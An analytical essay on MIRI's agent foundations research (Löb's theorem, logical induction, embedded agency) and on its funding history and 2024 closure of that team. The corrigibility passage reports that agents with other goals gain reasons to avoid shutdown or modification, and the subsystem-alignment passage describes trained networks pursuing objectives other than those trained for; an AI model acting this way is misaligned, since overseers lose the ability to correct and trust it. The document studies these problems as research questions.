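An agent that improves itself has to decide whether to trust the improved version. Suppose it acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that an action is safe. It is considering a more capable successor that will also act only on proofs in *T*. It cannot check every action the successor might take, because then the successor would not be more capable. It needs a general argument that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. If □*P* stands for "*T* proves *P*", the agent needs *T* to prove, for each action *b*,

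□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out in general. If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* already proves *P*. So unless *T* already proves an action safe, the agent can't establish that a proof of its safety would be reliable. If *T* proved the implication for every statement, including 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself. Any consistent system *T* with enough arithmetic and the usual rules for reasoning about proofs contains an *S* equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", or □*S* → *P*.

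1. If *T* proves *S*, it proves □*S* → *P*. It can also verify that it has proved *S*, which gives □*S*, so it proves *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
2. Suppose *T* also proves □*P* → *P*. Combining the two gives □*S* → *P*.
3. But □*S* → *P* is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has proved *S*, and therefore proves □*S*.
4. From □*S* and □*S* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

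An agent can get around the theorem by building a successor that uses a weaker system, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one reliable. But then each generation reasons less powerfully than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft, and MIRI called it the Löbian obstacle.

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial way round it in 2015. They implemented a principle of the form □*P* → *P* in HOL4, a working theorem prover, by adding a strong assumption from set theory that let the prover reason about a model of its own logic. This was still a long way from a safe AI system, because modern networks do not choose actions by searching for proofs, and nobody had a formal definition of "safe" to use as *P*.

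### Prices on mathematical statements

Proof is also too strict a standard for most reasoning. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π should think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7, even though the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a replacement, the logical inductor, which they defined in terms of a market.

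On each day *n*, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow but reliable theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day in response to the prices. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

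On a given day, the trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of marking statements true or false that respects the basic rules of logic and the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the market prices a statement at $0.40 and its negation at $0.45. A trader buys one share of each for $0.85. Exactly one will pay $1, so the trader is guaranteed a $0.15 profit either way. If the market repeats the error with a new statement every day, the trader is $150 ahead after 1,000 days without ever risking a loss. No trader can keep profiting this way from a logical inductor, so the two prices must approach a total of $1.

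The same pressure improves guesses about unsolved problems. If the market kept pricing shares in statements like "this digit is a 7" at $0.30, and only a tenth of the statements turned out to be true, a trader could sell the shares for an average profit of $0.20 each. It would have to limit its open bets until the theorem prover settled earlier ones. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient trader could find, the price must approach $0.10, possibly long before anyone calculates those digits.

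Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist. Their algorithm combines all possible traders, each with a limited budget, and each day finds prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. They also proved that the prices settle down and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices approximately. If it expects its future price for a statement to be above 80 cents, its present price comes to be about that high. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the trust is probabilistic.

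This was the strongest result of the programme, but engineers still could not use it. The algorithm is far too slow for practical problems. The guarantees describe what happens eventually, so the prices could be poor for a very long time. The theory also does not specify what an agent should want or how it should act on its beliefs.

### The embedded agency problems

In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant regrouped the open problems under the name "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, runs on physical parts, and can change itself. They divided the resulting difficulties into four problems.

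Decision theory is hard for such an agent because its own choice is one of the facts it reasons about. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and chooses by proving what would follow from each. If it proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it would take the $5. The statement it proved would then be true only because its premise, that the agent takes the $10, is false. An argument like Löb's can produce such a proof. Researchers had no generally accepted definition of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

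The best theorems here concern programs that can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two programs play, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let *P* be "both cooperate". If *P* is provable (written □*P*), each program finds the proof it needs, so both cooperate. This gives □*P* → *P*, and Löb's theorem then gives *P*. Patrick LaVictoire and others developed this approach from 2013. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper in which Andrew Critch extended it to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. The approach works for programs with simple, readable rules, which a trained network does not have.

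Embedded world-models are an agent's picture of a world too large for it to represent in full. Earlier theories of ideal learning kept the learner outside its environment and gave it unlimited computing power. Logical induction partly relaxed these assumptions. In 2016, MIRI researchers and colleagues showed how equally powerful agents could reason about one another without an infinite regress. However, these agents consult a "reflective oracle", which no ordinary program can compute exactly. There was still no complete account of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

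Robust delegation covers the Löbian obstacle and the problem of keeping a more capable system correctable. In one version of the second problem, researchers look for goals that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or stop others from pressing it. One proposal adjusts the agent's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build successors that obey it. MIRI's 2015 paper on the subject mostly showed why such proposals fall short.

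Subsystem alignment is the problem of parts of an agent working towards goals of their own. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a network that pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on. Their paper was an argument with no central theorem, but it was closer to real systems than most of the proved results. Researchers later tested versions of the worry on language models.

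### Donors and an unconvinced funder

Until 2016 MIRI depended mostly on individual donors. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for the year and expected little money from companies, because the work had little near-term commercial relevance. In 2015 MIRI received about $1.6 million, only $167,000 of it in grants. MIRI (2016) reported a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson. That autumn's fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors against a target of $750,000, and later donations made up the difference.

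One first-time donor to MIRI that winter explained the decision publicly. Two or three years earlier, the donor had thought that MIRI's abstract work might matter eventually but was less urgent than building an academic field of AI safety, and Toby Ord had made a similar case in 2014. By late 2016 the field was growing quickly and mainly lacked people. MIRI lacked money and now made up a smaller part of the field, so the donor thought an extra dollar would do more good there. The donor was still not convinced by MIRI's agenda, or by anyone else's, and wanted a portfolio of several. The donor also expected that, as AI improved, demand for immediate safety work would draw money away from long-term research.

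This comes close to a deliberate hedge, and the donor wrote it before the forecasts shortened. But it is one person's reasoning about one annual donation, and the donor gave no probability that AI would arrive late.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had far more money and examined the research much more closely. In 2016 it asked MIRI for five notable recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisors, including Amodei and Steinhardt, reviewed the papers, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The result that became logical induction got no outside review, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

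The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The first-time donor thought this unfair, since finding the right way to state a problem can be harder than solving it. MIRI had predicted that without long discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been right, but it left outsiders with little way to tell good work from bad.

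The advisors strongly agreed that the research was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of its funding gap, and gave $500,000 for one year. It thought its assessment could be wrong, and that MIRI added people and unusual ideas to a small field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

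Open Philanthropy's grant looks more like insurance against having misjudged MIRI than a bet on late AI. Most of the uncertainty Open Philanthropy described concerned the quality of MIRI's research, and it gave no probability for a longer timeline. It did show signs of deliberate hedging, since it identified in advance a scenario in which the research would probably fail and said it would be unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

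### Larger grants for a changed programme

Open Philanthropy then gave much more, and sooner than it had planned.

| Grant | Amount | Term | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Uncertainty about its own assessment, diversity of research, past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Similar pros and cons, with a committee setting the amount |
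| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Similar pros and cons, with a committee setting the amount |

The grants add up to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 in 2018 for a separate project to help programmers and other technical people retrain for safety work (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018).

One review had a large effect on Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's research. According to the funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in safety, and it had never before found such a person so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Most of its advisors' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also worried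 less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded other groups in the field.

From 2019 a committee of staff and outside advisors set the amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and the funder averaged their votes. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was highly uncertain about the right amounts and was not providing as much oversight as it wanted. Its page for the 2019 grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, contains no new assessment of the research. The committee may have had better reasons than it published, but an outsider cannot tell whether any member considered timelines.

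Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, the 2020 award came to $4.38 million a year, nearly nine times the 2016 figure. MIRI (2020) put this at roughly 60% of its expected budget. An increase of that size is harder to explain by habit than a steady renewal would be.

Other funders gave MIRI less. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $488,994 in July 2018 and $100,000 in 2020. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports safety research, gave $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000 that year.

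These grants were for general support, and MIRI was changing what it worked on, so their growth does not show growing support for agent foundations. In July 2016, MIRI began spending about half its research time on a machine-learning agenda, as its *New paper* (2016) announced. In early 2017 it shifted much of its effort again, to a new programme with far more hands-on programming. So although the large grant of October 2017 was based on a theorem in agent foundations, it funded an institute that had already made other work its priority.

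Open Philanthropy made all four grants while long timelines were the usual view, before forecasts first shortened sharply later in 2020. We can therefore infer from them how much it was willing to give MIRI under long timelines, but not how it would respond to shorter ones.

### The engineering programme and its failure

MIRI's researchers kept most of the 2017 programme private, so its technical content is hard to judge. They wanted new foundations for building AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. They hoped to find forms of machine reasoning that people could understand directly. In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results.

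A year later, MIRI stopped treating the programme as its main effort. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began new experiments.

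Shorter timelines thus helped to end MIRI's engineering-heavy programme in 2020, but its agent foundations work continued. The same update describes Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. It also covers infra-Bayesianism, in which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel model how an agent can reason when the true world may lie outside all of its hypotheses. Both were new mathematical frameworks that were not ready for use on a real system.

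The theorists may have escaped the cut partly because MIRI's main effort, which had just disappointed its leaders, was a different project. One MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became central to later discussions of agency. This is an insider's opinion, and influence on other researchers is less than the agenda had promised. The team kept working until MIRI closed it in 2024.

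## 2021–2024: Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team

At the end of 2020 MIRI had money but no main research plan. Its leaders had lost faith in its engineering programme, and it was considering whether to host a wider range of research approaches, commit to a single new one, or salvage ideas from the engineering programme. None of these became its main work. By mid-2024 MIRI was mainly a policy and communications organisation, and the agent foundations team had left.

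### The search for a new plan

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in late 2023, described the intervening years in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. During 2021 and 2022, staff looked for more promising plans, debated with other alignment researchers and wrote up many of their background views. They also continued the older research programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI did not try to enlarge it.

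Yudkowsky and Soares thought the older research had achieved something, but that results were coming too slowly given how soon they expected AGI, according to a 2022 forum comment by a MIRI employee that neither of them had checked. The employee hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever one worked. The employee added that MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope". So at that point MIRI's leaders had stopped working on slow research themselves but were still willing to support people who did.

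### What changed in 2023

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. They already thought AGI might be close, and the new models made some of them more pessimistic about how much developers still had to discover. If dangerous AGI needed few or no new algorithms, a company could build it mostly by making its existing models larger, and theorists could not count on a long wait for the next breakthrough.

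In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was, using a definition from Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, or about 2038, but one answer of 52 years must have raised it considerably. The much larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran the same autumn estimated a 50% chance of a somewhat different milestone by 2047.

MIRI staff sound more alarmed in later statements. In *The Problem* (2024), they write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

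Nine years is not obviously too short for theory. One reader of the strategy update argued that researchers could solve the technical problem within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to it, and many of those shared the same assumptions. The reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest, and that Einstein and Newton each made several major discoveries in about a year. As famous successes, these examples are poor evidence of how often a small group stays stuck, but they do show that the poll alone was not enough reason to close the team. MIRI's leaders also had to believe that the problem would take much longer than the time available.

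Yudkowsky and Soares did believe this, and went further. According to the strategy update, both thought people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. On this view, even a long delay in AI development would do little to help the existing theorists.

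Meanwhile MIRI's leaders had become more hopeful about politics. Until recently MIRI had thought an international agreement would be so difficult to reach that it placed much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress on one. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

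### From the new strategy to the closure

In the January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

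Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. Thiergart argued that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards, and expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would have more impact over the next one to three years than substantial regulation. Thiergart only partly defended the agent foundations team, wanting to use its experience to develop theoretical frameworks that would support regulation, which would have meant changing its work.

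The update gave no sign that the team would close. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team, and MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that it was "continuing to support various technical research programs". But the team's future was already in doubt. Abram Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the process leading to the closure took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

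MIRI then announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor, which would have meant receiving and managing its donations while the team otherwise ran itself. It already had this arrangement with AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. MIRI's leaders decided against both options but did not explain why.

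Some supporters of the research came to think a separation would help it. An adviser to the team had drafted an open letter against the closure, partly because theorists might be needed if AI systems became able to assist them. After talking to the team, the adviser concluded that its members would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their own problems, than in one that had little hope for their work. Another commenter thought leaving MIRI might make it easier for them to get grants from funders who disliked its politics. But the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda.

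### Three separate reasons

MIRI's most general reason for closing the team was lack of time. Its leaders thought alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, was progressing too slowly to prevent a catastrophe unless governments delayed AI. But that reason applies to all alignment research, and MIRI kept some of its own.

A MIRI employee who answered questions about the announcement gave a more specific reason for closing this team, writing that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was better for the research to exist than not. The leadership's reason seems to me the more informative explanation, because it distinguishes the work MIRI closed from the work it kept. However, MIRI did not point to an insoluble problem or a failed approach, so it is hard to tell whether the leaders had lost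 confidence in the mathematics or just thought it would take too long.

The change in public opinion gave MIRI a better use for its staff and money, but it was no reason to think less of the theory. An organisation with enough money could have paid for both. MIRI's accounts largely show whether it had enough.

### Whether MIRI ran out of money

MIRI received roughly $6.4 million in gifts in 2020, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and spent $7.7 million. It says the support it received in 2020 and 2021 meant it did not need another fundraiser for several years. Its annual spending was highest in 2020 and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million. Even at the 2022 rate, it would have spent more than $21 million from 2021 through 2024.

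In late 2024 MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had planned a fundraiser but decided it did not need one, partly because its investments had done well.

MIRI has not said what the agent foundations team cost. If it cost, say, $1 million a year, keeping it for the second half of 2024 would have reduced MIRI's reserves to $15.5 million. Keeping it through 2025 would have raised that year's expected spending from $6.5–7 million to $7.5–8 million. The reserves would then have lasted about two years, which is what MIRI normally aims for. So MIRI could probably have afforded the team, though with less room to hire other people.

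Money may still have influenced the decision. MIRI was building two new teams and did not know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for policy work. But a shortage of money doesn't easily explain why MIRI's leaders also turned down fiscal sponsorship, under which the theorists would have raised their own funds and MIRI would have provided little more than administration.

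MIRI's later finances and hiring plans also suggest that it didn't close the team to save money. Its spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, and it expected to end that year with reserves of about $10 million before any new donations. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Going into 2026, MIRI planned to hire for communications and governance, and I found no sign that it meant to rebuild the agent foundations team.

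MIRI had made policy its main work by the time of these later gifts, so they should not be counted as funding for long-horizon theory, even though MIRI was the organisation best known for it.

### Who does the research during a halt?

If governments did stop AI development, someone would still have to use the extra time for research. A commenter on the closure announcement asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor work on problems it thought people would eventually have to solve. The commenter argued that even if the plan was to halt AI and wait for smarter people, those people would benefit from having as much earlier work as possible to build on.

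Another commenter expressed the idea as a product:

benefit of a delay = length of the delay × rate of useful alignment research.

A delay has no research benefit, however long it lasts, if nobody does useful research during it. If ten researchers would work through a two-year halt, closing half the groups beforehand could waste about half of the halt. This estimate leaves out other benefits of a delay, such as the extra years people would live before a catastrophe and the chance to agree on better rules. It also assumes all research is equally useful, which MIRI's leaders did not believe.

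The MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to support new directions. It was mainly trying to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the problem, in case somebody had a better idea. It was also open to alignment and other projects that would be valuable with or without a halt. By the employee's account, the theory team had not met MIRI's standard for such projects, so the closure did not mean that MIRI had rejected research during a halt altogether.

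I find this reply reasonable but incomplete. If a halt lasted for decades, as MIRI hoped, there would be time to train new theorists, and losing a few years of work in 2024 would matter little. If it lasted two or three years, an existing team would be much more valuable than one assembled after the halt began. MIRI could leave that team to other funders, since it thought the research worth having. But that only works if other funders pay for it, and the researchers had no settled source of support when MIRI announced the closure.

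### The alignment research that MIRI kept

MIRI's *Research* page describes alignment as "a fairly small part" of the organisation's activities. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including about $2.3 million for research, and the research figure also covered most of its governance work. A former head of MIRI's communications team, who left early in 2026 to do independent alignment research, says MIRI never stopped such research because it does not want to halt AI forever and will eventually need a technical solution.

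The best-documented example is Max Harms's work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. MIRI's earlier shutdown-button proposals were for agents that also had other goals, and almost any such goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down or changed. Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal, so that it has no competing goal to protect. The host of Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* introduces Harms as a MIRI researcher who considers this the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control of it.

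Harms's proposal is also theoretical, so MIRI did not simply replace theory with experiments. But researchers could test parts of it on current models, which is much harder to do with a proof about an ideal reasoner. When Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice, and Harms was looking for collaborators.

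### Was MIRI hedging, or slow to change?

MIRI's funding of the agent foundations team from 2021 to 2023 looks somewhat like inertia. MIRI's leaders already thought that slow research was unlikely to finish in time, yet the team stayed the same size while total spending fell from $7.7 million to $5.4 million. If the team cost $1 million a year throughout, its share of spending rose from 13% to 19% as MIRI's leaders became less hopeful. If the team had been a deliberate hedge, its share would normally have fallen.

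MIRI may have had a good reason to keep the team. It had no better plan in those years and had said in 2020 that it might want a more varied set of projects. Keeping a productive team while looking for something else would have been sensible, especially as the team would have been hard to reassemble. MIRI didn't publish a probability that AI would come late or a date for reviewing the team, so it is hard to tell from the record whether it kept the team for this reason or out of habit.

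The closure is strong evidence against both inertia and sunk commitment. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and supported its research for about a decade. If personal responsibility made people cling to failing projects, as Staw's experiment suggested, they should have been among the last to close it. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" when it announced the closure, and one employee later gave a personal view that the team had been a "slam dunk". Both opinions are compatible with closing the team, since a programme can have been a good investment in 2015 and a poor one in 2024.

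Closing the team could even be consistent with hedging. Suppose MIRI's leaders saw a 5% chance that the theory would have enough time to mature, either because AI development was halted or because it progressed slowly. With equal leverage, the simple formula would give slow work 5% of the budget, or $280,000 out of $5.6 million. That might pay for one or two researchers but not a team, so MIRI would have had to spend more than it thought justified or close the team. The 5% is only an illustration, and MIRI never explained its decision in these terms.

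The simplest reading is that MIRI's leaders stopped believing in the programme and then found something they preferred to do. Shorter timelines contributed to both, but the theorists stayed for another three and a half years after Yudkowsky and Soares decided in 2020 that AGI was close enough to abandon their own engineering project. During that time, no major funder appears to have told MIRI to keep the team or to close it. Most of MIRI's money came as general support, which left the choice to MIRI.

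## 2022–2026: Private funders and the remaining agent foundations groups

The theorists who left MIRI in June 2024 needed new funders. By then, two events that had little to do with AI timelines had changed who gave money and to whom. The first was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February and committed about $160 million within months, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the week of the collapse and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

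OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the date of a funding cut in early 2023 doesn't help distinguish the two causes.

Before FTX collapsed, money had been easy to find. In late 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had $9.6 million to give away, and one of its advisers later wrote that any of them, if given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part for lack of good applications. The fund gave more after the collapse. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists grants totalling about $18 million for 2022, $42 million for 2023 (including $9.6 million from a partner programme, Lightspeed Grants) and $24 million for 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, or about $37,000 a grant. Small projects could therefore still get money,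 though the two funds together were giving much less than the Future Fund had promised.

The second event was Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several small areas, which Open Philanthropy announced in June 2024. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. To explain the decision, Moskovitz mostly cited the attention that unusual grants took and the harm they did to reputation, and the funders' public statements did not name agent foundations. Theorists may have been affected indirectly, because Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures' support. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the forum where theorists publish much of their work, and receives grants on behalf of some of them.

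Moskovitz soon returned to funding this part of the field. Besides the large gift to MIRI in 2026, he was one of the bigger funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share the cost of projects they each want to fund.

### What the theorists raised

Abram Demski appealed for support in August 2024, when he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had applied for grants but not yet received any, and had set up a page where readcould pledge a monthly sum. The highest pledge level was initially $50 a month, so he would have needed 167 donors at that level to raise $100,000 a year. Commenters urged him to ask for much more.

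Demski planned to keep working on "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is the problem behind the Löbian obstacle. He also wanted to work more openly, because he had come to think MIRI's secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from feedback.

The clearest record of what such researchers later received is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It covers several small groups:

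- The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tries to bring more people into this kind of theory.
- The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is Vanessa Kosoy's group. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda looks for mathematical guarantees about how agents behave as they learn.
- John Wentworth, often working with David Lorell, studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would form many of the same concepts because of how the world itself is structured.
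- Sam Eisenstat and James Payor both did theoretical research at MIRI.

The fund had three panels of advisers, called tracks, and it also allocated some money by averaging all the advisers' opinions. The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of these groups.

| Recipient, 2025 | Main Track | Freedom Track | Calculated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE (grants of $165,000 and $79,000) | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
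| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Eisenstat | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| All six | $634,000 | $691,000 | $342,000 | $1,667,000 |

Two other groups are missing from the fund's lists for 2024 and 2025. Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, studies when a system that behaves like an agent must have the internal structure of one. Orthogonal tries to write down a mathematical goal that even an extremely powerful AI could safely pursue. In mid-2026 two of its members were helping run AFFINE, and the team was asking donors for enough money to pay itself the minimum wage for two months.

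The six recipients in the table received 4.9% of the $34.3 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists only one of them, Eisenstat, with $103,000 out of $19 million, or about 0.5%. The published lists leave out a few grants, so the 2024 figure may be a little higher.

Timeline forecasts lengthened far too little during 2025 to justify a share nine times as large. There are more ordinary explanations. MIRI's researchers had only just become independent in 2024, and some of the groups may not have applied that year. The advisers were also mostly different people, and they had more money to give away. The Freedom Track alone directed $14 million, though the fund had expected $2–4 million.

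Half of Eisenstat's money went through MIRI, which had declined to act as sponsor for the agent foundations team as a whole. Soares and Bourgon were two of the six Main Track advisers in 2025, a year after they closed the team, and that track gave the six recipients $634,000. The fund doesn't publish each adviser's choices, so the other four may have been responsible for the grants. But if Soares and Bourgon did support the work with Tallinn's money, that would be consistent with their having closed the team at MIRI.

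### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and its advisers "recommenders". It works roughly like this:

1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, an advance that individual "speculators" can approve. An advance guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application.
2. Jaan Tallinn, whose money it is, chooses the recommenders. There were twelve in 2025.
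3. Each recommender draws a curve for an application, showing how much good each further dollar would do. In earlier rounds they did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between the two.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
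6. Software then hands out the money in small steps. As participants in earlier rounds described it, each $1,000 goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves currently rank highest, and that recommender's curves send it to the application where it would do the most good. The software updates the curves and repeats the step until the money runs out.
7. Tallinn can make final changes.

Speculation grants, which are paid as advances, can make up most or all of a small theory project's award. Wentworth had already received $200,000 of his $258,000 as an advance. Payor's $210,000 advance was larger than the panel's eventual recommendation, and in such cases the recipient keeps the larger sum.

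Unlike a majority vote, the process can fund a group that only one recommender supports. Suppose eleven recommenders think a theory group is worthless, while the twelfth thinks its first dollar would do 10 units of good, with the value of each additional dollar falling steadily to zero at $500,000. All twelve also have plenty of other projects that would do 4 units of good per dollar. The twelfth recommender will give the group $300,000, the point at which its next dollar would do only 4 units of good. If the recommenders had averaged their opinions first, the group's first dollar would have scored 10/12, or about 0.8, which is below 4, so the group would have received nothing.

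A grant-maker who decides alone applies one forecast to every application. If that person gives late AI a 5% chance, every slow programme is discounted equally, and most are likely to be rejected together. With a panel, each programme needs only one member who expects AI later or has a different idea of why the work is useful. If each of twelve recommenders independently had a 20% chance of favouring a particular programme, the chance that at least one did would be 93%. The real figure would be lower, since Tallinn picks people he trusts and they talk to one another.

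By the same calculation, a programme has a 70% chance of getting through five annual rounds with a new panel each time. A theory group can therefore survive this way for several years, but it can't plan on doing so. Everyone has to apply again each round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that recommenders change and that past grants don't guarantee new ones. Most of the 2025 grants also went to recipients who weren't on the previous year's list, so institutional inertia and sunk commitment are poor explanations for them.

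In the calculated average's allocation, these six recipients got 9.6% of the money, about twice their share of the whole round. This suggests that the groups didn't depend on the protection the S-process gives to unpopular projects. It doesn't prove that most recommenders liked the work, because a few very high ratings can pull up an average.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. It looks like a clearer case of individual recommenders funding a project that had little support from others. In 2025 it was awarded $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from the three Freedom Track recommenders, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the calculated average. Even this is ambiguous, because once one recommender has funded a project, the others have less reason to. All but $20,000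 of the award was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could collect only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of June 2026.

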